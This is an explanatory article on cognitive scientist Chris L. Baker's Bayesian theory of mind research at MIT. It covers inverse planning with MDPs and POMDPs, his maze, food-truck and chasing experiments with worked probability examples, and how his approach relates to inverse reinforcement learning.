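# Chris L. Baker: from Bayesian theory of mind at MIT to autonomous trucks

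## Baker's training and the question he took up at MIT

Chris L. Baker is a cognitive scientist who builds mathematical models of how people work out what others want and believe from the way they move. He did this work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), mainly with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe. He founded the autonomous-driving company ISEE in 2017 with Yibiao Zhao and Debbie Yu, according to the company's *About* page. He is easy to confuse with Chris I. Baker, a vision scientist at the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), who moved to MIT in 2003 according to his NIMH biography.

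Philosophers and psychologists had long held that we understand other people by assuming that they act sensibly, given what they want and believe. Baker and his co-authors turned this informal idea into a model that makes numerical predictions. Given a person's path through a maze, the model assigns a probability to each possible destination, which researchers can compare with human viewers' ratings. Others still build on the approach. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), a paper on animation, traces a long line of research in cognitive science back to Baker, and *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) cites his 2011 and 2017 papers.

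### Theory of mind and the assumption of rationality

*Theory of mind* is psychologists' term for the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to them. The term goes back to a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Philosophers' comments on the paper prompted a stricter test, the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In its best-known version, Sally leaves her marble in a box and goes outside, and Anne moves it to a basket while Sally is away. Children are then asked where Sally will look when she returns. Three-year-olds overwhelmingly answer "the basket", where the marble really is. Children don't answer "the box" until they are around four or five. In his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker (2012) explains that psychologists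 put such weight on the right answer because a child cannot get it from her own knowledge of where the marble is and has to represent what Sally believes.

The task depends on language, and much simpler experiments suggest that some understanding of other people comes far earlier. In a 1998 study that Baker describes, Amanda Woodward showed infants of five and six months an arm reaching repeatedly for the same one of two objects. She then swapped the objects' positions. The infants looked longer when the arm reached to the old place and grasped the other object than when it reached to the new place for the same object, as if they had expected it to go for the same object again. When an arm-shaped pole made the same movements, they looked equally long in both cases.

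Two proposals suggest what kind of knowledge a six-month-old could be using. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we predict what people will do by assuming that they have sensible beliefs about their situation and will act rationally to get what they desire. He called this the intentional stance. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed a simpler version for infants, the teleological stance, which leaves out beliefs. It relates only an action, a goal and the environment, and it requires the action to be an efficient way to reach the goal in that environment. Their experiments with moving shapes on a screen indicated that twelve-month-olds can infer any one of the three from the other two. Both stances share an assumption that Baker calls the principle of rationality.

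Suppose a colleague gets up from her desk. Two corridors lead out of the office, and both reach the printer room and the kitchen, but the left one is the shorter way to the printer and the right one is the shorter way to the kitchen. She turns left. Most onlookers would infer that she is going to print something. They would be applying the principle of rationality in reverse, reasoning from her action to the goal that makes it sensible. If the door to the right-hand corridor were locked, they couldn't infer her goal from the left turn, because she would have to go that way for either room.

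Baker's main complaint about the older accounts was that they cover qualitative patterns but leave out how strongly onlookers draw an inference and how that strength changes with the situation. He also saw a circularity in them. To get a prediction from an informal theory, a psychologist has to consult her own intuitions about what people would think, but those intuitions are what the theory is supposed to explain.

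### Bayes' rule and a model of planning

Baker's remedy combines two pieces of mathematics. The first is Bayes' rule, which prescribes how to revise a probability in the light of evidence. An observer starts with a *prior*, the probability of each possible goal before anything has happened. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed actions if the agent had that goal. Multiplying the two and rescaling, so that the results for all goals add up to one, gives the *posterior*, the probability of each goal after the observation. In Baker's notation, where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to":

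P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The likelihood is the hard part, because nobody has a table of how often people with a given goal turn left in a given building, and such a table wouldn't apply to a new building. Baker therefore computes the likelihood from a model of planning, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP describes a planning problem by its states, the actions available in each state, the transitions (which state each action leads to, and with what probability) and the costs or rewards. In the office, the states are positions, the actions are steps, and each step has a small cost until the walker arrives. In Baker's golf example, the state includes the ball's position, each shot has a cost of one stroke, and the transitions are uncertain because a difficult shot may land almost anywhere.

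Baker's agents are only approximately rational. They usually choose the action with the lowest expected cost, as a perfect planner always would, but sometimes choose a worse one. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × value), where value is the negative of the action's expected cost and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action.

An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. The short way to either room takes ten steps and the long way fourteen, each step carries a penalty of one, and β is 0.5. The short way is then exp(0.5 × 4), or about 7.4, times as probable as the long way, so their probabilities are 88 and 12 percent. The colleague goes to the kitchen on 70 percent of her trips and to the printer on 30 percent. After she turns left, the printer scores 0.30 × 0.88 = 0.26 and the kitchen 0.70 × 0.12 = 0.08, so the probability of the printer rises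 from 30 to about 76 percent. If the right-hand door were locked, she would turn left whatever her goal, so both likelihoods would be one and the probability of the printer would stay at 30 percent.

Baker calls this procedure *inverse planning* because it works back from an agent's observed actions to the goal that would make those actions a sensible plan. He compares it to vision, which researchers often describe as inverse graphics because the brain has to recover the scene that produced the image the eye receives. Both problems are ill-posed, since many goals fit any short stretch of walking and many scenes fit one image. The choice among them therefore depends partly on the prior.

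An ordinary MDP assumes that the agent knows the whole state of the world, which is a serious limitation for theory of mind. If someone had moved the printer overnight, the colleague might walk to the room where it used to be, and an observer using only an MDP would misread her. An MDP cannot explain Sally's search for her marble for the same reason. To handle such cases, Baker later used the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent does not see the whole state and must act on beliefs about it.

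### From Washington to MIT

Baker earned a B.S. from the University of Washington in 2004. He first encountered computational neuroscience, machine learning and social robotics there, in the lab of his research adviser, Rajesh Rao. He worked closely with two of Rao's doctoral students, Aaron Shon and David Grimes, and says their research on Bayesian imitation learning had a lasting influence on his own. Their work is related to his because a machine that learns by imitation does better if it can tell what its teacher is trying to achieve. In 2006, Deepak Verma and Rao published a probabilistic model of action understanding that used the rationality assumption. Baker criticized that model, and similar ones from artificial intelligence, because nobody had compared their output with human judgments.

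He then moved to MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences to work with Tenenbaum as his adviser. Science of Intelligence's *Josh Tenenbaum* page describes Tenenbaum as best known for theories of cognition as probabilistic inference in structured models, which he has applied to learning concepts, causal reasoning and language, among other things. Theory of mind was a new topic for the lab. Baker recalls the plan as "a somewhat risky proposition" for both the field and the lab, and writes that Tenenbaum convinced him it would succeed. The direction seems to have been settled early. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) already treated the problem as inverting a model of an agent who tends to act rationally. It reported that the model reproduced several infant inferences qualitatively and fitted adults' predictions in a new experiment quantitatively.

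During Baker's first semester, Saxe and Tenenbaum organised a "Computational Mindreading Group", whose other key members were Whitman Richards, Konrad Körding and Kobi Gal. Saxe had completed her doctorate at MIT in 2003 and, according to her curriculum vitae (Saxe Lab, 2021), was a junior fellow at Harvard until she joined the MIT faculty in 2006. Baker says she used her knowledge of theory of mind research to guide the group to the earlier work and the open questions.

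Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist on his advisory committee, encouraged the work on beliefs, which was close to her own field, and made suggestions for it. She co-authored the 1998 paper on planning in partially observable domains that Baker's group cites for the POMDP. Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist on the committee, made sure he evaluated his results rigorously. Noah Goodman was his closest collaborator after Tenenbaum and Saxe, and worked with him on the chasing and fleeing research and several other papers.

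In his thesis, Baker acknowledges more than a dozen other co-authors, several of whom worked with him on how people read social behaviour. Tomer Ullman, Owain Evans and Owen Macindoe joined Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum in 2009 on a model of how observers recognise that one agent is helping or hindering another. Ullman and Baker later worked with the developmental psychologist Kiley Hamlin, who tested preverbal infants on similar scenes. Julian Jara-Ettinger became his main partner on a second experiment about beliefs and perception, which they published in 2017.

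### The claims of the thesis

Baker submitted the thesis in May 2012 and received his doctorate that June. In it, he reviews earlier computational work and identifies what a new approach could add. The plan-recognition programs of the 1980s inferred people's plans by logic and could not handle uncertainty. Later programs used probabilities, but their designers either set the probability of each action by hand or estimated it from recorded behaviour, so the programs had little basis for inference in situations nobody had recorded. The approach closest to Baker's was inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated in 2000. It uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward function the agent is maximising. Baker acknowledges that it treats agents as purposeful and uses probabilistic inference, and finds it lacking only in how it represents mental states.

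In his own framework, which he named Bayesian theory of mind (BToM), an observer attributes mental states by applying Bayes' rule to a model of an approximately rational agent. The first of his three claims for it is that people have structured causal models of other minds, in which perception shapes beliefs, and beliefs and desires together produce actions. People can run such a model forward to predict behaviour or backward to explain it.

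Baker's second claim is that models of approximately rational planning, in which agents maximise expected gains and minimise expected losses, can express what people know about other minds. He calls this a kind of "intuitive economics". He holds that observers expect others to behave more or less rationally in particular situations, and explain them by finding the mental states that make their behaviour look most rational. This could be true even though decades of psychology experiments have shown that people often plan badly, but observers may well reach wrong conclusions when they do.

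The third claim is that experiments can decide between rival versions of such a theory. Participants watch agents move about a simple two-dimensional world and rate what those agents want or believe. A model receives the same scenes, and the researcher compares its output with the participants' ratings. Baker also tested simpler alternatives on the same scenes, including rules based only on the direction of movement, to find out whether a model of planning was necessary at all. One of his stated aims was to account for the social knowledge that infants acquire in their first year, but he tested his models on adults, which served that aim only indirectly. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) acknowledged in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* that the age at which children can make such inferences is still an open question.

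Each of the three main chapters grew out of a paper. Chapter 2, on inferring goals with MDPs, is based on *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), published in *Cognition*. Chapter 3, on inferring beliefs and desires together with POMDPs, is based on the conference paper *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011). Chapter 4 covers goals that involve another agent, such as chasing and fleeing. It is based on the earliest of the three papers, a 2008 conference paper with Goodman and Tenenbaum, and uses Markov games, which extend the MDP to several agents who act at the same time.

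### The years between the doctorate and ISEE

Baker stayed at MIT until he founded the company. According to the company's profile, *ISEE*, on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle, he completed a postdoc and then did further research in the same department. The profile includes neither dates nor a title for the later post. His publications are consistent with this account. In March 2017, he still listed the department as his affiliation on his paper with Jara-Ettinger. He had implemented the models for that paper and helped run both experiments.

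One project from this period moved inverse planning towards practical assistance. In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015) studied how people recognise the intermediate steps in someone else's task. Their 29 participants each saw sets of eight paths through a toy warehouse and inferred which items the worker had been sent to collect. The model's inferences correlated with the participants' at 0.973, compared with only 0.644 for a version that analysed each path separately, without combining evidence across the eight. The researchers then used the model in a simulated helper, which had to guess a worker's remaining items partway through a job and fetch one of them.

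Zhao, the future chief executive of ISEE, was by then in the same laboratory. He and Baker are listed as organisers of a workshop at CogSci (2016), the annual cognitive science conference, with Tenenbaum's Computational Cognitive Science lab as their affiliation. Fortune (2018) later described Baker as Zhao's "lab partner" at MIT.

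## How people infer a goal from a path

Baker's method of inferring a goal from a path changed little between his first conference paper in 2005 and his thesis in 2012. He and his co-authors varied the kind of goal an observer might infer: a single fixed destination, a destination that can change along the way, or a destination with a stop before it.

Baker and colleagues began with a 2005 experiment in which they showed sixteen adults animations of a mouse in a box with one internal wall. They told the adults that the mouse had learned a more or less direct route to a piece of cheese. In one condition, the mouse took such a route on each of four runs from different starting points. In the other, it always ran to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box before turning to the cheese. After each run, the adults rated which of two routes the mouse would take from a new starting point, a direct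 one or one through the middle spot. In the first condition, they expected the direct route throughout. In the second, they expected the direct route at first but grew more confident of the detour with every run.

Bayes' rule prescribes this kind of gradual change of mind. The researchers gave their model a prior favouring the simple goal of reaching the cheese over the complex goal of reaching it by way of the spot, but the detours were more probable under the complex goal. The numerical match was less impressive than the pattern, because they fitted a curve with two adjustable parameters to only eight average ratings.

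The same model reproduced the pattern of an infant experiment by Gergely and his co-workers, in which an adult switched on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, most infants copied the head-press if her hands had been free, as though it were part of her goal, but only a few did if she had wrapped herself in a blanket and couldn't use her hands. In the computer version, an agent took the same three curved paths with and without an obstacle in the way. The model attributed a goal that included the detour only when there was no obstacle to explain it.

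### From a maze to a probability

The next experiments used a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. Baker describes it as an MDP whose state consists of the positions of the agent, the walls and the possible goals. In each square, the agent can stay where it is or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares, unless a wall is in the way. Staying or moving along a row or column costs 1, and a diagonal move costs √2, the distance it covers. The costs end when the agent reaches its goal, so a sensible agent takes the shortest path. Nobody told the participants about these costs. Baker assumes that people already have similar expectations, and he says that future research should test this.

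A program then solves the planning problem once for each possible goal. For every square s, it finds the value V(s), which is minus the total cost that the agent should expect to pay before it arrives. The value of taking an action a from that square is

Q(s, a) = V(s′) − cost(a)

where s′ is the square to which the action leads. Baker's rule for noisy choice, known as *softmax*, turns these values into probabilities:

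P(a | s, goal) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) ÷ (sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions)

V depends on the agent's later actions, which themselves depend on V, so the program starts from a guess and recalculates until the numbers stop changing. The probability of a path given a goal is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Bayes' rule then converts these path probabilities into a posterior probability for each goal.

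In a simple example, an agent has one of two equally likely goals, A or B, and chooses between two actions. The action it takes is better than the other by one unit of cost if its goal is A, and worse by one unit if its goal is B. With β at 2, the softmax rule gives this action a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, under A and 0.12 under B. Because the two goals were equally likely at the start, the posterior probability of A is also 0.88. A second step of the same kind multiplies the odds of A by the same factor, about 7.4, and raises its probability to 0.98. With β at 0.5, the factor is only about 1.6, and the probability of A is 0.62 after one step and 0.73 after two.

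β therefore sets how fast the observer becomes sure, as well as how reliably the agent acts. At zero, the agent wanders at random and its path is no evidence of anything. At a very high β, one step off the shortest path to a goal almost rules that goal out.

### Four assumptions about goals

Baker compared four models, which share this calculation and differ in what they assume about goals.

M1 assumes that the agent has a single, fixed goal. It treats any detour as noise, so it can fit winding paths only when β is low.

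M2 allows the goal to change. After each action, the agent redraws its goal with probability γ. It may draw the same goal again, so with three goals and γ at 0.25, it switches after about one action in six. The observer therefore moves a share γ of her belief back to the prior before she weighs the next step, and earlier evidence gradually counts for less.

M3 keeps the final goal fixed but allows subgoals, which are squares the agent must visit on the way. A parameter κ sets how probable a subgoal is before the observer sees anything.

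H, short for heuristic, uses only the latest movement. Other psychologists had proposed similar rules to explain how people decide whether a moving shape has intentions. Baker built H by setting γ to 1 in M2, which removes the effect of earlier steps. H still uses the planning model, including the walls, to evaluate the latest step.

Suppose the agent in the example, with β at 2, takes two steps that favour A and then one that favours B just as strongly. Under M1, the probability of A is still 88 percent, because two steps outweigh one. Under H, it is 12 percent. Under M2, with γ at 0.25, it is 43 percent, so the one step favouring B is enough to make B slightly more likely than A.

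### Three experiments with aliens

In each experiment, participants watched what they took to be videos of an intelligent alien species moving about its environment. Models with more parameters can fit a wider range of data, so the researchers repeatedly fitted each model's parameters to a random sample of the data and measured how well its predictions correlated with the rest. The table gives the average correlations.

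| Model | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal | Experiment 3: new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2, changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3, subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H, latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Experiment 1 had 16 participants and 99 stimuli. Participants watched an alien move through a maze with three possible goals, marked by letters. A wall, which had a gap in some mazes, stood between the alien's starting point and two of the goals, A in the upper right corner and B in the lower right. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. When the alien walked round a solid wall, they gave A and B similar ratings, since it had to go that way to reach either. When it walked round a wall with a gap, they thought B much less likely, because an alien heading for B would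 have gone through the gap.

H's score was within a hundredth of M2's. On most trials the alien was heading for one place, so its latest step pointed to the same goal as its whole path, and all four models gave similar results. The exceptions came after ten or eleven steps in the mazes with a gap. At the tenth step, the alien's recent movements were equally consistent with A and B as the goal. Participants who had seen it go round the wall rated A nearly twice as likely as B, but H gave the two about the same probability. If the alien then turned towards B, participants changed their minds at once, while M1 still gave A the higher probability. Only M2 closely matched participants' ratings in both cases.

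Baker reports that M2's lead over H was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but the lead comes from this small group of trials. It is evidence that people remember the path. It is weaker evidence on whether they need a model of planning, because H contains one too and none of the four models ignored the walls.

Experiment 2 separated the models more sharply. Another 16 people saw 95 stimuli made from the same paths. They watched each path to its last stopping point, then judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier marked point. M1 and M3 matched these judgments poorly because they assign one final goal to the whole path, so their answer is the same at every point. M2 combines the steps before and after the marked point, so it can infer that the alien was heading for A at first and for B later.

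The best-fitting β fell from 2 to 0.5, and the best γ rose from 0.25 to 0.65. Participants seemed to expect the aliens to be more erratic. Baker suggests that the instructions may be partly responsible, since participants were told that the scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. The question may also have encouraged people to think of goals as changing, because asking about someone's goal at one moment implies that it could have been different at another.

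Experiment 3 returned to the idea behind the mouse and the cheese. Its 23 participants saw an alien take up to four complete paths to one marked goal. They then rated which of two new paths the alien was more likely to take from a different starting point, a direct one or one that passed through a possible subgoal. The researchers varied whether the example paths were direct, whether there was a wall, and how far out of the way the subgoal lay.

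People expected the detour when earlier paths had bent towards the same spot for no visible reason, and more strongly when the detour was long. They didn't expect it when a wall explained the bend. M3 reproduces these judgments through a trade-off in Bayes' rule. A subgoal makes a crooked path more probable, but a subgoal could be in any of many squares, so each has a low prior. Several large deviations through the same square are enough to overcome that low prior, but one small deviation isn't. M1 always predicts the direct path, regardless of earlier paths. M2 can learn that the alien heads for the middle spot half the time and for the final goal the other half, but it can't predict which comes first.

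No single model matches people best in all three experiments because each makes a different simplification. Someone watching a stranger can presumably consider both that the stranger changed their mind and that they had an errand on the way. Baker proposed that participants chose the kind of goal that best explained the paths they were shown. To check this, he calculated how probable the paths in each experiment were under each model, without using anyone's ratings. The paths were most probable under M2 in the first two experiments and under M3 in the third, the same models that had matched people best in those experiments.

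This result supports the proposal only modestly. Baker offered the proposal to solve a puzzle in data he already had, and the first two experiments used the same set of paths, so they are hardly separate tests. The agreement also covers only the top-ranked model, since H came second in matching the ratings but explained the paths of Experiment 1 worst.

### The same inversion in machine learning

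Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell formulated it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), makes much the same inference but assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. One reason to have a machine infer rewards is that it is very hard to write a reward function by hand that never rewards undesirable behaviour, for instance when training a language model to be polite, as AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains. Baker and colleagues listed inverse reinforcement learning among the keywords of their 2009 paper, and the thesis treats it as another name for inverse planning.

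Both methods face the problem that many motives fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every path optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Ng and Russell narrowed the choice by preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour was clearly better than the alternatives. Baker narrowed it with a prior that the agent wants to reach a place, possibly by way of another place, and is penalised for distance. In 2005, Baker and colleagues argued that people, too, attribute much more structured motives than conventional inverse reinforcement learning allows, usually involving particular objects or other agents. However, their participants had an easier task than most inverse reinforcement learning programs, because in the first two maze experiments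 they only had to choose among three letters.

The two fields also measure success differently. An engineer wants to find the agent's actual reward, while Baker wanted to predict the answer people give. A model that made the same mistakes as people would therefore serve him better than one that was always right.

In his thesis, Baker criticizes inverse reinforcement learning for leaving out mental states. This fairly distinguishes it from his later models, which use POMDPs to represent beliefs, but overstates how much it differs from his maze models. The agent in those models has goals but sees everything, so it has no beliefs that could differ from the facts. In this respect, the maze models are close to inverse reinforcement learning with a psychologically motivated prior.

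### Agents who plan badly

The second claim of Baker's thesis is that his theory, which is built on rational planning, describes what observers expect of other people. On this view, the theory can hold even though real people forget their keys, take wrong turnings and lose at chess. He cites a 2005 argument by Saxe that observers overestimate how rational others are, and uses it against the rival view that we understand others by simulating what we would do in their place. Observers who simulated would carry their own irrationality over into their predictions.

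The maze experiments can't settle that dispute, as Baker acknowledges. People probably navigate simple mazes nearly optimally, so an observer would reach the same conclusions by simulating their own planning as by applying a theory of rational action. An observer who relied only on having watched many people walk around might reach them too.

His answer also leaves open whether observers can do the calculation when a task allows many possible plans. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) tested this with 47 adults in Japan in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan Predictability*. Nakahashi had worked with Baker on the warehouse study. Participants saw part of an agent's route as it collected coloured shapes, and rated four items it might be trying to build. Each shape had several copies, so the agent could build the same item in many ways. Full inverse planning,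 which weighs all of these plans, had a correlation of 0.765 with the average ratings, compared with 0.916 for a model that gives more weight to plans an observer could easily foresee. Across the nine tasks, full inverse planning fit the ratings less well when the agent had more kinds of shape still to collect (a correlation of −0.714).

The authors designed the tasks so that the two models would favour different items, so the gap is probably wider than it would be in everyday scenes. They also found that some participants matched full inverse planning better than the alternative. Baker's correlations in the maze experiments use average ratings, which can hide such differences between participants.

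Another difficulty is that observers seem to expect certain mistakes. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) replaced the ideal planner with one that searches a few steps ahead, acts on a partial plan and plans again. The program keeps a set of guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, and extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it. In a pilot study with eight people, the program's inferences correlated with the participants' at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a standard Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning that uses the softmax rule.

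The new program was also much faster. In a puzzle with about 100,000 states, it needed about three seconds, while the standard method spent about 55 minutes on preparation without reaching a stable solution. Tenenbaum was a co-author, and the group was thinking about AI systems as well as psychology, because a machine meant to help people should not take a failed attempt as evidence that they never wanted to succeed.

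*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), by several of the same researchers, made a fuller comparison with human judgments. It allowed for confused goals and slips in carrying out actions, as well as short-sighted plans. In one puzzle, an agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It spends a key on the first door without collecting the keys it will need later, and gets stuck. The 18 participants included in the analysis recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened. The softmax model's estimate shifted towards a yellow gem instead, because an agent that had worked out the whole puzzle and wanted the red gem was unlikely to use the key that way.

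In a second experiment, with 27 participants, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word and produced "paer". People took this for a misspelling of "pear". The softmax model gave a higher probability to "reap", which was fewer moves away. The new model correlated with people's judgments at 0.87 in the gem puzzles and 0.86 in the spelling task.

The softmax model still matched people well when a short-sighted plan in the spelling task added only one or two moves, because a little random noise can account for a small mistake. In Baker's mazes, an agent can undo any mistake by walking back, which helps explain why such a simple account of human error worked so well there.

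## Inferring beliefs, desires and social goals

The aliens in Baker's mazes knew where everything was, so an observer could explain a strange route only by a change of goal, a stop along the way or a wrong move. Real people may also take a strange route because they believe something false. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum opened their 2011 paper with the example of Harold, who walks across campus to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wants a book and wrongly believes the library is open. But he might be almost sure it is closed and need the book so badly that even a small chance of getting it is worth the walk. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box.

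A strong desire and a weak belief can therefore produce the same walk as a weak desire and a strong belief. An observer has to infer Harold's desire and beliefs together, by comparing combinations of the two, because each conclusion depends on the other.

### A student looking for lunch

Baker's standard example is a hungry student on a campus that three food trucks visit: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. There are only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. When the student leaves his office, he sees the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. He walks past the Korean truck until he can see round the building, then turns back and eats at the Korean truck. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appears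 in the scene.

Baker's model of the student is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The program first works out which parts of the campus the student can see from each square. The far spot is hidden from the office door and comes into view at the corner of the building.

What he sees changes what he believes. His belief consists of a probability for each possible arrangement of the trucks, and he updates it by Bayes' rule:

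new belief in an arrangement ∝ P(what he sees | arrangement, his position) × old belief in it

Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 70 percent chance that the Mexican truck is in the far spot, a 10 percent chance that the Lebanese truck is there, and a 20 percent chance that the spot is empty. These numbers stay the same while he walks to the corner, because he would see the same things on the way in all three cases. When he sees the Lebanese truck, his belief that it is there rises to nearly 100 percent. It falls just short because the 2011 model allows a small probability that he overlooks something in plain view.

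He then plans based on his beliefs. Each truck has a value to him and each step subtracts 1, so he weighs a certain meal nearby against the chance of a better one. Suppose the Korean truck is worth 40 to him and is five steps away. The corner is five steps beyond it, and the far spot is another five steps on. Going straight to the Korean truck gives him 40 − 5 = 35. If he goes to look and finds the Mexican truck, which is worth 80, he gets 80 − 15 = 65. If he doesn't find it, he goes back to the Korean truck and gets 40 − 15 = 25. Looking is worthwhile if he thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the Mexican truck is there. If Mexican food were worth 120 to him, any chance above one in eight would be enough.

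The observer inverts all of this at once. For a single action, the calculation that Baker and colleagues set out in 2017 is:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The factors on the right represent the student's planning, his belief update, his perception and the observer's prior. The planning factor uses the same softmax rule as the maze models. For a longer path, the program repeats the calculation at each step, using the new belief from one step as the old belief in the next.

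The table applies this to the student, with β set to 0.2. To keep the table short, we assume that the observer considers only four combinations of belief and desire and thinks them equally likely at the start. The student's favourite truck is worth 80 to him, and the other truck that might be hidden is worth 20. "Expected" means that he gave that truck a probability of 70 percent and the other 10 percent.

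| Favourite truck | Truck he expected | P(goes to look) | P(turns back from the Lebanese truck) | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.97 | 0.98 | 81% |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.23 | 0.98 | 19% |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.97 | 0.0003 | under 0.1% |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.23 | 0.0003 | under 0.1% |

The student turned back even though the Lebanese truck was only five steps away, so it is almost certainly not his favourite. The observer is less sure what he expected to find, because someone who loves Mexican food will sometimes go and look even when he doubts that it is there.

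### Desires, beliefs and percepts in the experiments

To test the model, the researchers made 78 animations by varying the layout of the buildings, the student's starting point, his route and the number of trucks present. The display shaded the areas he couldn't see. Sixteen people from MIT's pool of volunteers rated how much the student liked each truck and judged what he had thought was in the hidden spot before he set off.

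In 2011, Baker and his co-authors analysed only the 54 animations in which the student finished his walk, because many participants had found the unfinished ones confusing. The model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. For the 2017 paper, they put the unfinished walks back in and removed five animations in which the student took a route that no belief or desire could justify. The correlations were then 0.91 and 0.78. Both papers describe the same number of participants, the same 78 animations and the exclusion of one person who misunderstood the instructions. The later figures therefore almost certainly come from a new analysis of the old ratings, not a replication.

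In 2017, Baker and colleagues compared BToM with three other models. TrueBelief assumes that the student knows where every truck is. NoCost assumes that walking takes him no effort. MotionHeuristic leaves out mental states and predicts the ratings from whether he moves towards or away from each parking spot, using weights fitted to the participants' answers. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which participants worked out where three food carts were.

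| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

BToM fit the belief ratings clearly less well than the desire ratings, and on beliefs it did no better than a rule based on the direction of movement. The researchers object that the rule's predictions mostly fall into two clusters, with little variation within either, while people's ratings are more finely graded. This criticism is fair, but the belief ratings from this experiment are still weak evidence that people use anything as elaborate as a POMDP. A better argument for BToM is that one model accounts for both kinds of rating, while the rule needed separate weights for each and came last on desires.

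In 2011, Baker and his co-authors explained the model's weaker fit for beliefs by arguing that actions reveal desires more directly. Someone who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows as directly what she believes is in it. Participants' belief ratings also varied more with small changes in the layout, as the model predicted.

The animations fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "checks the far spot and comes back", and participants' desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual animations had no detectable relation to people's desire ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07) and a modest relation to their belief ratings (0.28). The model therefore predicts well what people conclude from a few kinds of walk, but the 0.91 correlation for desires doesn't represent 73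 independent successes.

The model does capture some subtle differences between the types. If the student looks round the corner, finds an empty spot and comes back, people can't tell whether he had hoped for Lebanese or Mexican food, and the model's inferences don't favour either one. If he has only just caught sight of the Lebanese truck and pauses, the pause counts as slight evidence, in both people's judgments and the model's, that he was hoping for something else.

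In the second experiment, 176 Americans recruited online saw a man's path but not what he was looking at. They knew he liked the Afghan cart best, then the Burmese, then the Colombian, and that either of the first two might be closed. They rated six possible arrangements of the carts in the north, west and east. In one scenario, the man sees the north cart, goes to look at the west one, then returns north without checking the east. He would have stayed in the north if the Afghan cart had been open there. If he had found the Colombian cart in the west, he would have gone on to the east to look for the Afghan one. So the Afghan cart must be in the west but closed, and he has gone back for Burmese food. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and BToM produced the same answer.

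This is the more convincing of the two experiments. It has eleven times as many participants, and the 95 percent interval for BToM's correlation, 0.86 to 0.94, lies entirely above those of the three alternative models. MotionHeuristic had a much lower correlation even with 48 fitted weights. The researchers also hadn't designed BToM to answer this question, which required participants to use an agent's mind to learn about the world instead of the reverse.

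### Chasing and fleeing

The models described so far involve a single agent. In a chase, each party's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends in turn on what the other expects. Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum modelled this as a Markov game and limited the depth of the reasoning. A level-1 agent has its own goal but no idea of the other's, so it expects the other to move at random. A level-2 agent assumes that the other is a level-1 agent, predicts its moves and plans around them.

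An agent whose goal is to approach another agent loses reward in proportion to the length of the shortest path between them, and one whose goal is to avoid the other gains reward in the same proportion. Both also lose reward for the distance they move. The observer then infers each agent's goal by inverting the planning model with Bayes' rule, averaging over what each agent might believe about the other.

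Blythe and other psychologists had suggested that people recognise a chase from the movements alone, such as one shape heading straight for another. In his thesis, Baker turned this into a rival model in which each agent takes the next step that brings it closest to the other agent, or farthest away if it is fleeing. In the better version, agents account for walls when measuring distance but still plan only one step ahead.

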